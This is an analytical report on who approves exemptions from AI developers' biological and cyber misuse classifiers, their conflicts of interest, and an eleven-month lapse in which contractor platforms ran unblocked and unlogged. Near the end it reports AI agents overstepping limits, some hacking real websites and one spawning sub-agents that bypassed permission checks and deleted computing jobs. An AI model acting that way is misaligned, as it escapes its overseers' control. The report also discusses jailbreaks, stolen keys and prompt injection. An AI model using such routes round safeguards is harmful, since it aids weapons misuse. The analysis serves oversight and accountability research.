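# Who approves exemptions from AI misuse safeguards, and their conflicts of interest

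## What an exemption is and who could sign it

Developers of advanced AI models restrict what those models will do in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because the same help that speeds up vaccine development or a security audit could help someone cause mass harm. The restrictions apply to almost everyone by default, but developers lift some of them for customers they trust. An exemption is a decision to remove or loosen a restriction for a named user, organisation or internal platform. The approver is the person or team whose approval puts the exemption into effect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run trusted access programmes, which are standing schemes through which outsiders apply for an exemption or a less restricted model. Both companies publish a good deal about who may apply, but much less about who approves the applications.

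Misuse classifiers do much of the blocking. They are separate models that read prompts and answers and block those that could help someone cause serious harm. Developers also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that defeat this training, so the classifier serves as a second barrier.

### What the classifiers block

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed its classifiers narrowly at long chains of instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not aim them at single facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, but accepted that they might catch a question about one by accident.

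About a year later, the safeguards blocked far more. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Questions that the classifier flags go to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests, which mostly helps patients, students and clinicians. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use the model for their work.

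In cybersecurity, users do not need Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's trusted access programme for security work, for everyday defensive tasks such as reviewing code, patching known flaws or sorting security alerts. The classifiers may block offensive tasks, such as confirming that an exploit works or running a penetration test, a simulated attack authorised by the system's owner. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of a newer model may search for software vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them.

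Vaccine researchers and security testers run into these blocks because their work overlaps with an attacker's. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of software that estimates how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads, which vaccine designers need and so would someone designing a worse variant. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, and that the safety system usually has no access to either fact.

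Better classifiers would help only in part. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably predict from a biological sequence whether the product will be dangerous, so a filter that inspects content is unreliable in the hardest cases. Developers also over-block on purpose. Anthropic blocks some requests that are very likely benign as a safety margin, reasoning that one misuse could be catastrophic. Tightening a classifier can also make it block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which retraining a classifier on new jailbreaks raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

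When safeguards block legitimate requests, the people affected are mostly doing ordinary work. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biomedical researcher complained that ChatGPT withheld part of an answer and pointed to Trusted Access instead. The same user had reported much the same problem a year earlier. One user's experience doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is real enough that *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing biological refusals, recommends opening some blocked content to verified scientists under institutional oversight while refusing the most dangerous material to nearly everyone.

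An exemption supplies context that the classifier lacks, but it also removes the classifier's protection. Anthropic's list of threats includes an attacker who wins approval as a trusted customer or steals a real one's access key. The company considers this unlikely because it vets trusted customers and monitors them afterwards. Its safety case therefore depends partly on the quality of its vetting decisions.

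### Five decisions

"Who approves exemptions?" runs together at least five decisions, and a different person could take each of them.

An exemption involves three decisions. The first is whether to create a programme that offers exemptions. Anthropic, for example, developed a biology access programme in partnership with the US government. The second is what applicants must show. A penetration-testing firm can be considered for the middle tier of Anthropic's cyber programme if it has a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. The third is whether a particular applicant meets the criteria. Anthropic aims to decide this within two days for its lowest cyber tier and two weeks for the middle one.

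Making an exception to the criteria is different from approving someone who meets them. Anthropic's cyber programme takes ordinary applications through an online portal and normally requires members to let Anthropic keep their data, so that it can watch for misuse. Organisations that hold a separate data retention exemption can join with zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and answers. Customers on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service currently need this exemption to join at all, and Anthropic tells them to ask their account team about it. Account teams are the sales staff responsible for a customer's contract and its renewal, so at least one kind of exception starts with sales.

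Finally, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Feldman and colleagues doubt that companies will use such powers freely, because a platform may fear losing the customer to a competitor or be unsure that a violation took place.

This report focuses mainly on setting criteria, approving applicants and making exceptions, because these decisions require a judgement about risk and also affect the interests of paying customers. Exceptions deserve the closest look because the written criteria no longer constrain the approver, and the customers best placed to ask for them are likely to be the valuable ones.

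### Who could decide, and which way each would lean

Four teams inside a developer could plausibly sign an exemption: safety research, safeguards, product and sales. The companies' job advertisements list duties but not performance targets, so the biases below are inferences from those duties and from ordinary incentives.

Safety researchers assess how dangerous a model is and how strong its protections must be. OpenAI's Preparedness team measures capabilities and sets targets for mitigation, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*. Such a team's members succeed by foreseeing severe harms, which should make them cautious about whole fields of work and perhaps inattentive to the merits of one laboratory. They also have a bias in the other direction, because a team that has already argued publicly that the safeguards suffice has some stake in believing that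 they still suffice after a few exemptions.

The safeguards team, called trust and safety at some companies, writes and enforces the misuse rules. Anthropic wanted someone to improve the accuracy, consistency and appeal coverage of its verification work (*Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity*, 2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Operations Lead, Critical Harm Operations* calls for enforcement that is accurate, fast, defensible and scalable. Pressure to be fast encourages quick approvals as well as quick refusals, but having to defend decisions tends to encourage refusal.

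If a reviewer approves a laboratory that later misuses the model, the approval is on file and colleagues will ask who gave it. If the same reviewer refuses an honest laboratory, a vaccine project may lose months, but nobody outside the laboratory is likely to trace the delay to the refusal. A reviewer who is blamed for misuse and gets no credit for useful access will refuse even when the expected benefit is much larger than the expected harm. Appeals partly correct this because wrongly refused applicants complain, but they don't catch wrong approvals because those applicants don't complain.

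Product staff are responsible for whether people can use the model and want to. Anthropic's *Product Manager, Safeguards (Cyber)* (2026) places the job in the company's product department and lists explaining business and technical trade-offs among its duties. The likely bias is towards fewer blocks and earlier launches. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company tried to keep its measures from hindering legitimate users, since that would make the model less helpful than its rivals. Pressure to launch early can also lead to more blocking at first. Anthropic says it chose very broad biology blocks for Fable 5 partly because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Any legitimate biologist blocked as a result might apply for an exemption.

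Sales staff have the clearest interest in seeing an exemption approved. Anthropic notes in its job advertisements that the pay ranges for sales roles include commissions and bonuses. An account manager whose customer threatens to leave over blocked requests gains directly from approval. How much the manager gains depends on the contract's value and the odds that anyone would trace later harm to the exemption.

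Companies do not always assign these functions to separate departments. OpenAI has advertised a biosecurity job within product policy. The person hired would help design trusted access, including the vetting of applicants and the duty to escalate. That person could be trained as a safeguards officer but report to an executive with product priorities.

An approver has a conflict of interest when approval benefits them or their employer in a way that could bias their judgement of risk. Having a conflict does not mean the approver decided badly. By this definition, every approver on the developer's payroll has some conflict when the applicant is a paying customer, even a reviewer on a fixed salary who never meets a salesperson. Moving the decision from the sales team to the safeguards team makes the conflict weaker and less personal but does not remove it.

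An independent review of exemption decisions is one done by people who neither report to the developer's management nor profit from the approval, so a second opinion from another department does not qualify. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes an arrangement that comes closer. Researchers who want hazardous data and code apply through IBBIS, a nonprofit biosecurity organisation, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The arrangement covers research material, not customers' use of a commercial model, and its independence depends on who appoints and pays the committee. Government involvement is harder to classify. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest cyber tier in collaboration with the US government. This brings in people from outside Anthropic's management, but they take part in the decision instead of examining it afterwards, and government teams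 can themselves apply to the programme.

### One request, from form to decision

Marlow Vaccines, an invented company, is developing an influenza vaccine, and the classifier keeps blocking its virologists' questions about viral proteins. No developer has published its full process for handling an exemption request. The steps below combine features of Anthropic's cyber programme and OpenAI's life-science programme, with reasonable guesses to fill the gaps. A different team could have the authority to sign off at each step.

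1. Marlow asks for an application. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions with service agreements, which request the form from their account representative. Sales could forward the request, delay it or coach the applicant. Where an online portal takes applications directly, sales has no such power.

2. Someone checks that Marlow is a real company and that the applicant works there. Software could do this, or a contractor following a safeguards team's playbook. Anthropic's enforcement analyst was to run a queue of access-control cases with contractor support, so the first person to turn down a company like Marlow might not be an employee at all.

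3. Someone judges the proposed work. Does it make scientific sense, does Marlow have proper biosafety controls, and does it need the blocked material? A safeguards analyst could decide, or a biologist from safety research. Feldman and colleagues would hand much of this step to research institutions, corporate laboratories included, which would vouch for their own scientists. Under that scheme Marlow would vet its own staff, and the developer would decide only whether to trust Marlow.

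4. Someone sets the scope. Marlow wants its virologists exempted and also wants to build the model into a tool for outside laboratories. In its cyber programme Anthropic treats use on behalf of customers as a separate application. Product staff have most to gain from a broad answer here, because the tool would bring new users.

5. Marlow's lawyers refuse to let the developer store prompts about an unpublished vaccine, although the criteria require storage. This is a request for an exception. The safeguards team could refuse it, or the account team could take it to an executive with a note that the contract is up for renewal.

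6. The safeguards analyst says no and the account team objects. The case now enters the escalation path, the route by which a disputed or unusual request reaches more senior deciders. If it ends with the head of safeguards, Marlow probably keeps the standard terms. If it ends with an executive who also answers for revenue, the earlier reviewers' caution may count for little.

7. The developer approves, and Marlow's own administrator chooses who gets access. Organisations in Anthropic's cyber programme can add people without reapplying, up to the limit of their tier, and in the higher tiers only from the team named in the application. The developer has approved an organisation, and the customer picks the individuals.

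Had the answer been no, a cyber applicant at Anthropic could try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

### What counts as evidence

Six kinds of document are relevant to who approves exemptions, including company policies and safety reports. Policies state a company's own rules, usually in general terms, while safety reports argue that particular measures are adequate. The redacted public version of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report says that exempted users go through a "manual vetting process" but does not name a team that runs it. OpenAI's life-science page lists the factors the company considers before granting access but does not name who assesses them. These omissions show a lack of public disclosure, but they do not establish that nobody is in charge or justify assuming that the safeguards team is.

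Application forms show what a developer asks, but not how much an answer affects the decision or whether anyone verifies it. For example, OpenAI asks in *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for its cybersecurity programme, whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one. Contract terms establish rights and duties, such as Anthropic's right to withdraw access, but they don't show whether the company has ever used that right.

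Job advertisements are unusually informative here because they assign responsibilities that policies leave vague. In August 2026 Anthropic's safeguards department advertised for a policy lead (*Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms*, 2026) who would be responsible for the company's access-requirements policy and consolidate the framework for its access programmes. This is fair evidence that the company wants the safeguards team to set the criteria for cyber exemptions. It does not show that the post was filled, that the policy lead would also approve applicants, or that product leaders could not overrule the lead.

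All of these documents record what a company promised or planned, not what it did. Approval logs, counts of refusals and exceptions, and minutes of disputed cases would show that, but the public page for Anthropic's cyber programme gives target review times and none of these. Incident reports also show what a company did, though they are rarer and need careful reading. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relaying a New York Times story, described users who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work before Anthropic cut them off. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to build a weapon, so the episode shows that it does withdraw access on suspicion alone. Nothing in the account suggests that these users held exemptions, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how well Anthropic's approvers choose whom to exempt.

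## Anthropic's exemptions from its biological weapons classifiers

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which includes its classifiers against biological weapons. It published two reports on these protections that month. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them, and the safeguards report introduced in the previous section argues that they are adequate. Both reports cover exemptions in a few lines.

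### Who qualifies

In the safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that it gives some users models without the classifiers where their "legitimate business needs require this". It manually checks whether each organisation is legitimate, has complied with Anthropic's policies, and keeps its information secure. In the companion report, Anthropic added that it offers this access to entities with which it has an "established relationship", but described the exemptions as applying only to certain classifier actions. A thief who took over an account with this narrower exemption would still face the remaining blocks. Because the two descriptions differ, it is unclear how much protection a typical exemption removes.

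Requiring an existing relationship makes sense for safety because Anthropic can check an existing customer's record for violations. An attacker who wanted an exemption would first have to set up a plausible organisation and use the model innocently for some time, which costs money and creates more chances to make a mistake.

But the condition also favours Anthropic's existing customers. A public health laboratory that uses a rival's model may be just as trustworthy and have a more urgent need, but it has no record of complying with Anthropic's rules. This gives prospective customers a reason to start paying Anthropic before they ask for an exemption. The staff who know a customer best are also likely to be the account team, who want the contract renewed. Anthropic did not specify in either report how long a relationship must have lasted, or whether an unpaid research partnership counts.

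In October 2024, Anthropic planned to judge potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use of the model would be, according to the change log for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The three vetting points of May 2025 cover trustworthiness in some detail but leave out public benefit. A legitimate business need is a weaker condition than public benefit, since a company that only wants cheaper research has one. If approvers don't weigh benefit, they have no principled reason to accept more risk for a vaccine than for a minor product.

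### The test of equivalent assurance

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the classifiers launched, allowed exemptions if the company set criteria for trusting a user with reduced safeguards and showed that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Its examples of such controls were vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response.

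For models open to the public, Anthropic had to show through adversarial testing that attackers could not consistently extract dangerous help. The clause let it drop the block for trusted users if vetting and monitoring gave as much confidence as the block had. To show that they did, Anthropic would need some estimate of how well each kind of protection works.

The safeguards report describes a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, in which 339 people got past them on the first of eight chemical weapons questions. Only four of those people answered all eight, each needing an estimated 33 hours or more. It also reports that a later version blocked 99.7% of attempts in an automated test that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks.

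Anthropic published almost nothing comparable about the vetting. In the table that matches each policy requirement to a measure, the entry for trusted users points to a two-sentence section on access controls. Anthropic did not give the number of applicants, approvals, refusals or withdrawn exemptions. Those numbers would show whether the vetting ever stops anyone, though they would not settle how good it is, since a low refusal rate could mean careless reviewers or honest applicants.

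A more direct and informative test would be for Anthropic to submit an application from an invented company with a convincing website and see whether it gets an exemption. Anthropic already pays outsiders to attack the classifiers. By February 2026 it was offering up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the whole range of test questions, and more than 100 people a month were trying to find one. It has not described a similar reward for getting an exemption by deception. The unredacted report may contain better evidence, but outsiders have to take the claim of equivalence largely on trust.

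### Could an attacker use an exemption?

An attacker could obtain an exemption or steal an exempted customer's access key, the code that identifies the customer's software to the model. Anthropic calls this "threat variant 4". In May 2025 it said this was unlikely, citing its vetting and monitoring, its efforts to detect leaked keys, and the security requirements it places on trusted customers.

The security requirements and the monitoring for leaked keys mainly protect against theft. Anthropic has only vetting and usage monitoring to protect against an applicant who lies. Its plan for checking whether the access controls still work relies on reports of leaked credentials, particularly from exempted organisations, so it would not detect a wrongly approved customer who uses its own key.

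Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole AI access keys during several break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The case doesn't refute the company's claim, because Anthropic's account does not mention an exemption and exempted customers have to meet extra security requirements. But it does show that a thief can keep using a stolen key for weeks. Anthropic assumes in its threat model that a novice would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to build a biological weapon, so three weeks on an exempted key could be long enough to matter.

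Monitoring matters more for exempted users than for anyone else, because no classifier blocks an answer before they see it. Yet Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, disclosed that the company had given less priority to offline monitoring, in which slower and more thorough classifiers look for misuse afterwards. Anthropic had not found the results useful enough to act on. The report still listed ongoing monitoring of trusted customers as a reason that threat variant 4 is unlikely. Anthropic may run a separate system for those customers. If it doesn't, its argument lost one of its main supports that month, yet it changed its conclusion only slightly, from "unlikely" to "unlikely, though not implausible".

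### Who decides and where a dispute goes

The safeguards report, the companion report of May 2025 and the February 2026 risk report all describe the vetting, but none names the team that approves individual exemptions. According to a note on the February passage, Anthropic removed some content for public safety reasons, so the internal version may name the team.

The job advertisements discussed in the previous section suggest that Anthropic's safeguards team approves exemptions, most clearly for cybersecurity. The team is also the most likely approver of biology exemptions, but that is an inference from how the company organises related work.

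The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive charged with carrying out Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, ranks above the vetting team. The officer's listed duties do not include approving individual exemptions, although the list is open-ended. Under Anthropic's safeguards report, the officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if the company learns of a change that could materially weaken the report's arguments. The theft of many keys from exempted organisations would probably count as such a change, but a dispute over one applicant would not unless it exposed a wider fault in the vetting.

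The officer has wide discretion over how to respond. Anthropic's examples include strengthening classifiers, increasing rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and repairing infrastructure. They don't include re-vetting exempted customers, though Anthropic separately reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on for a customer who appears to misuse the model or exceed the exemption's scope. The February risk report repeats most of the conditions Anthropic watches for, but the 30-day deadline no longer appears with them.

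Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether the safeguards as a whole were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share that decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The board approved changes to the policy, but the procedure did not bring particular customers to its attention. The chief executive also has to care about revenue, so a dispute between sales and safeguards that reached this level would go to at least one person with an interest on each side.

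The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. The chief executive and the officer now approve a risk report every three to six months and tell the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already pose much the same danger. Anthropic has promised to track any departure from the safeguards described in a risk report and to disclose it, generally in the next report, so the public could wait months to learn of a looser approach to exemptions.

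Both versions also require the officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. An agreement to exempt thousands of people at one company looks like a major contract, so this review is the clearest point at which a senior officer might examine a single customer. But a contract can be consistent with the policy even if exempting the customer is risky. Anthropic's published description of its largest exemption does not mention such a review.

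Staff who think an approval was wrong can report noncompliance. Under version 2.2, they could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had also helped to decide that the safeguards were adequate. A separate route to the board existed only for complaints about the officer's conduct. The current policy lets staff choose whom to report to, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect staff who report from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It must promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and it may also inform the public.

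To use this process, an employee has to identify a commitment the company broke. Suppose a safeguards analyst refuses Marlow Vaccines, the invented company from the previous section, and the account team gets the exemption approved anyway. Under version 2.2, the analyst could argue that the controls on Marlow did not give equivalent assurance. In the current policy's summary of planned mitigations, Anthropic commits to keep access controls for exempted users and to keep its protections at least as robust as before, but it does not repeat the requirement of equivalent assurance. One doubtful approval would hardly prove that protections overall had become weaker.

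Anthropic released an updated reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted it in March. According to Anthropic's change log, the policy lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This helps somewhat, but the process is for staff, so a laboratory that Anthropic has refused an exemption cannot use it.

### Customers on other companies' clouds

Many customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and an exemption system would be easy to evade if one platform had laxer rules. Version 2.2 of the policy therefore required Anthropic to document how its models met the same criteria on a partner's platform. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "uniform access controls" as one of its measures for meeting them. This suggests that cloud providers do not set their own criteria for exemptions, but it is unclear whether their staff pass on applications or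 vouch for their own customers. The safeguards report gives no further detail because Anthropic keeps the documentation internal for confidentiality.

Monitoring varied more between platforms than the access controls did. Anthropic disclosed some technical differences in how it reviewed conversations afterwards, and that review matters most for exempted users. By February 2026 Anthropic was sending identical sets of test prompts through Amazon, Google and its own service to check that each blocked the same content. These tests would detect classifiers that had failed on a platform, but would not identify customers who should never have been exempted.

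### More exemptions and more people who need them

The February 2026 risk report gives the only figures in these documents on how many people have exemptions. One major life sciences company, unnamed in the report, can have up to 10,000 exempted users. Claude Gov, a version for classified US government networks, needs no classifiers, and Anthropic is willing to serve as many cleared users as it has capacity for. The US government vets these users through its security clearances. All other exemptions together covered a few hundred users. If the life sciences company uses its full allowance, its single approval may account for well over nine-tenths of the exempted users among commercial customers.

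Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions to individual employees of large organisations who demonstrably need them. Previously, one approval covered the whole organisation. The change reduces the risk from a dishonest employee at an honest company. Anthropic still reviews security for the organisation as a whole, but it does not explain who judges whether an employee needs access. If Anthropic's own staff spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 people, it would take one reviewer about 42 full working weeks. It seems more likely that the customer makes most of these choices, as customers do in the cyber programme, but Anthropic has not said so.

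In the same month, Anthropic began to assess whether an organisation's activities or intended use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. This restored part of the October 2024 plan, because approvers now consider the planned work as well as the applicant's reliability. But the assessment covers only added risk, and Anthropic redacted part of its description of the new criteria.

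More exemptions mean more risk, even if the vetting stays equally good. Suppose, for illustration, that each exempted user independently had a one in 10,000 chance each year of misusing the access or losing it to an attacker. The chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 3% with 300 users and about 64% with 10,300. The true rate is unknown and could be far lower, and most such events would not lead to a weapon. But as the number of exemptions grew, Anthropic would have to keep improving its vetting and monitoring to hold the total risk steady. In February, the company wrote that it expected to grant more exemptions and would need to keep improving the process.

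Anthropic also has a commercial reason to grant more exemptions. It launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, and its head of biology described a decision to invest heavily in the field (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The companies most likely to need a biology exemption are therefore also customers that Anthropic is trying to win.

Anthropic then broadened what the classifiers block. In February they targeted known weapons, and Anthropic doubted that extending them to block help with novel weapons would justify the harm to beneficial research. The July policy commits the company to cover a wider set of uses once a model can replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapons project. In 2025 biologists needed an exemption only for work close to weapons research, but because of the broader blocks on Fable 5, drug developers now need one to use that model for routine tasks.

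Anthropic has started to formalise how users apply for exemptions. Its *Usage Policy* names a Life Sciences Verification Program through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, and leaves eligibility to the programme's own criteria. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's blocks in August, it promised "trusted access pathways" for advanced biology. If the programme has dropped the rule about established relationships, open applications would suit newcomers better, but would also bring in more applicants with no history to check.

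Broader blocks also undermine part of Anthropic's original safety argument. In May 2025 Anthropic reasoned that few people would look for jailbreaks, because the classifiers blocked only a small range of uses and legitimate users could apply for exceptions. The range is no longer small, so the argument now depends on how quickly and fairly Anthropic handles applications. If honest biologists wait months for an answer, some will look for jailbreaks, and attackers can reuse any that become public.

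Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces the gap to work by contractors. Since the classifiers launched in May 2025, the gap must have included February 2026, when Anthropic published its count of exempted users. That count covered the exemptions Anthropic knew it had granted, but not the people who were using its models without classifiers unnoticed.

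## Anthropic's contractor platforms: classifiers off for eleven months

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological weapons classifiers had blocked nothing on its contractor platforms from May 2025, when it first released models with those protections, until April 2026. On these dedicated platforms, contractors recruited by outside companies (vendors) talk to Claude and judge its answers. AI developers use such judgements, known as human feedback, to train and test their models.

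About 50,000 people had access during those months, and they had some 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations and ask about anything, including pathogens. A contractor who can only rate a fixed set of answers has far less chance to extract help with a weapon.

### How one setting removed two protections

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything. It also meant that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so anyone looking for a dangerous conversation would have had to search the raw transcripts.

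The loss of logging helps explain why the gap lasted so long. If logging had been on, dangerous requests that nobody had blocked would have accumulated in the log, and someone would probably have asked why. The absence of flagged requests should itself have raised suspicion, because some of the work on the platforms was red-teaming (deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model), and red-teaming on biology should set off the classifiers often.

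There may have been a sensible reason for the setting. Anthropic's own teams used the same infrastructure as the contractors, and staff who study how a model behaves without classifiers need to see its unblocked answers. Their test prompts would also clutter a log meant for real misuse. Engineers may have considered the platforms internal because Anthropic ran them, even though most of their users worked for someone else. The published accounts don't confirm this.

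By February 2026, Anthropic was sending test prompts through its own services and those of its cloud partners. Sending them through the contractor platforms would have exposed the problem, but the company apparently did not do so.

### Who in effect decided

The setting in effect exempted 50,000 people, almost five times as many as Anthropic's exemptions for commercial customers could have covered in February 2026, even if its largest life sciences customer had used its full allowance.

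The Next Web, ai.rud.is and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) all describe the gap, but none identifies a person or team who authorised the setting for contractors. Someone may have approved it, or it may have applied by default without anyone considering the question. The second explanation fits better with Anthropic's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An engineer presumably connected the platforms to the setting, but may not have realised that doing so meant deciding whom to trust with an unblocked model.

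If so, the exemption took effect without anyone approving it. The vendors' recruiters effectively decided who got it, because the people they hired for this work got unblocked access with the job. Anthropic did not vet the contractors itself. It wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", a term that Clubic paraphrases as low-level malicious actors. Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

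The recruiters had little reason to screen more strictly. A vendor that supplies workers generally earns more by filling places quickly, so it has a conflict of interest when it also decides which applicants are safe. But the recruiters' ignorance of the risk probably mattered more than this conflict. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Anthropic told vendors the classifiers were off. A recruiter who thinks the job is rating chatbot answers will look for people who write well and work reliably, with no obvious reason to ask whether an applicant might want to build a weapon.

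Customers, by contrast, had to pass Anthropic's manual vetting. Marlow Vaccines, the invented company from earlier sections, would have needed to pass it before its virologists could ask freely about viral proteins. One of those virologists could have taken part-time work with a vendor and asked the same questions without being blocked or logged. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show equivalent assurance, which it could hardly have done for platforms it had left out of its risk analysis.

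In a separate incident in April 2026, some vendor staff broke the rules by using Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The company contained the incident within 90 minutes of discovering it.

### The search for misuse

After learning of the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, to screen the messages people sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The search covered the transcripts Anthropic had retained, according to ai.rud.is, so it could not have found misuse in any it had deleted. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

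| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could help with either research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, whereas its threat model involves weeks of repeated use.

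This is real evidence in Anthropic's favour. A contractor who bluntly asked for help with a weapon would probably have shown up among the 62. It also seems unlikely that many attackers sought vendor jobs to exploit the missing classifiers, since even Anthropic did not know they were off. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the setting affected Claude's training to refuse dangerous requests, and that training would have stopped some attempts.

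A careful attacker would have been much harder to find. Anthropic now wants to store customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because, according to a summary by ai.rud.is, the requests in a weapons project can look harmless one by one and alarming only when read together. None of the accounts mentions Anthropic grouping the transcripts by person, so a contractor who spread a project over many short conversations might never have triggered a flag. The contractors also averaged 2,660 exchanges each, far more than the dozens of queries that Anthropic assumes a novice would need.

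The search was weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic had singled out red-teaming as a job an attacker could have got, yet staff read only 30 of those transcripts. If they drew the 30 at random from the 378 flagged ones, and ten of the 378 were real misuse, there would be about a 43% chance that the sample contained none of the ten. Clubic describes the red-teamers as internal teams, which would make infiltration less likely, but Anthropic's footnote implies that vendors also hired people for this work.

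At ten minutes each, one person could have read the other 348 in about 58 hours. That would have been worth doing, but it would not have shown whether anyone kept dangerous answers for private use, because a red-teamer who does so leaves the same transcript as one who reports them. Anthropic would have learned more by checking the backgrounds of the contractors who obtained the most dangerous answers, but none of the accounts mentions such a check.

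The accounts also give no estimate of how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could have estimated this by counting how many of its red-teamers' deliberate requests for harmful biological content the model flagged. The Next Web describes the model as screening "every human turn". If it saw only what people typed and not Claude's answers, it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous reply.

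### Why the risk rating rose

Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. In the August report, it also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from very low to low, but because of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic raised its risk rating even though its search found no clear misuse, because the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is reasonable. Anthropic's February assessment of the danger had not considered platforms that tens of thousands of people used, and the company had no particular reason to think this was its only such omission.

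Other failures at Anthropic support the inference because, as with the contractors, a safeguard was missing and no alarm went off. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

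In another case, recounted on ai.rud.is, nobody seems to have approved the exemption either. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's AI use or monitoring it automatically. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Staff found out when they noticed that jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

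An outsider might also exploit an exemption even if Anthropic had vetted the customer correctly. In the August report, Anthropic considered an agent that runs without classifiers and browses the internet. An attacker could plant instructions on a web page (prompt injection), and the agent might follow them and do work towards a biological weapon.

Anthropic rates hijacking exempted agents as extremely unlikely to give anyone meaningful help. One of its arguments is that if hijacking agents this way worked reliably, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and nobody has reported a significant operation of that kind. This is decent evidence against hijacking as a routine method, but weaker evidence against a single targeted attack. Someone who wants a weapon needs to hijack only a few exempted agents, and may put in more money and effort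 than would make sense for a thief looking for cheap computing.

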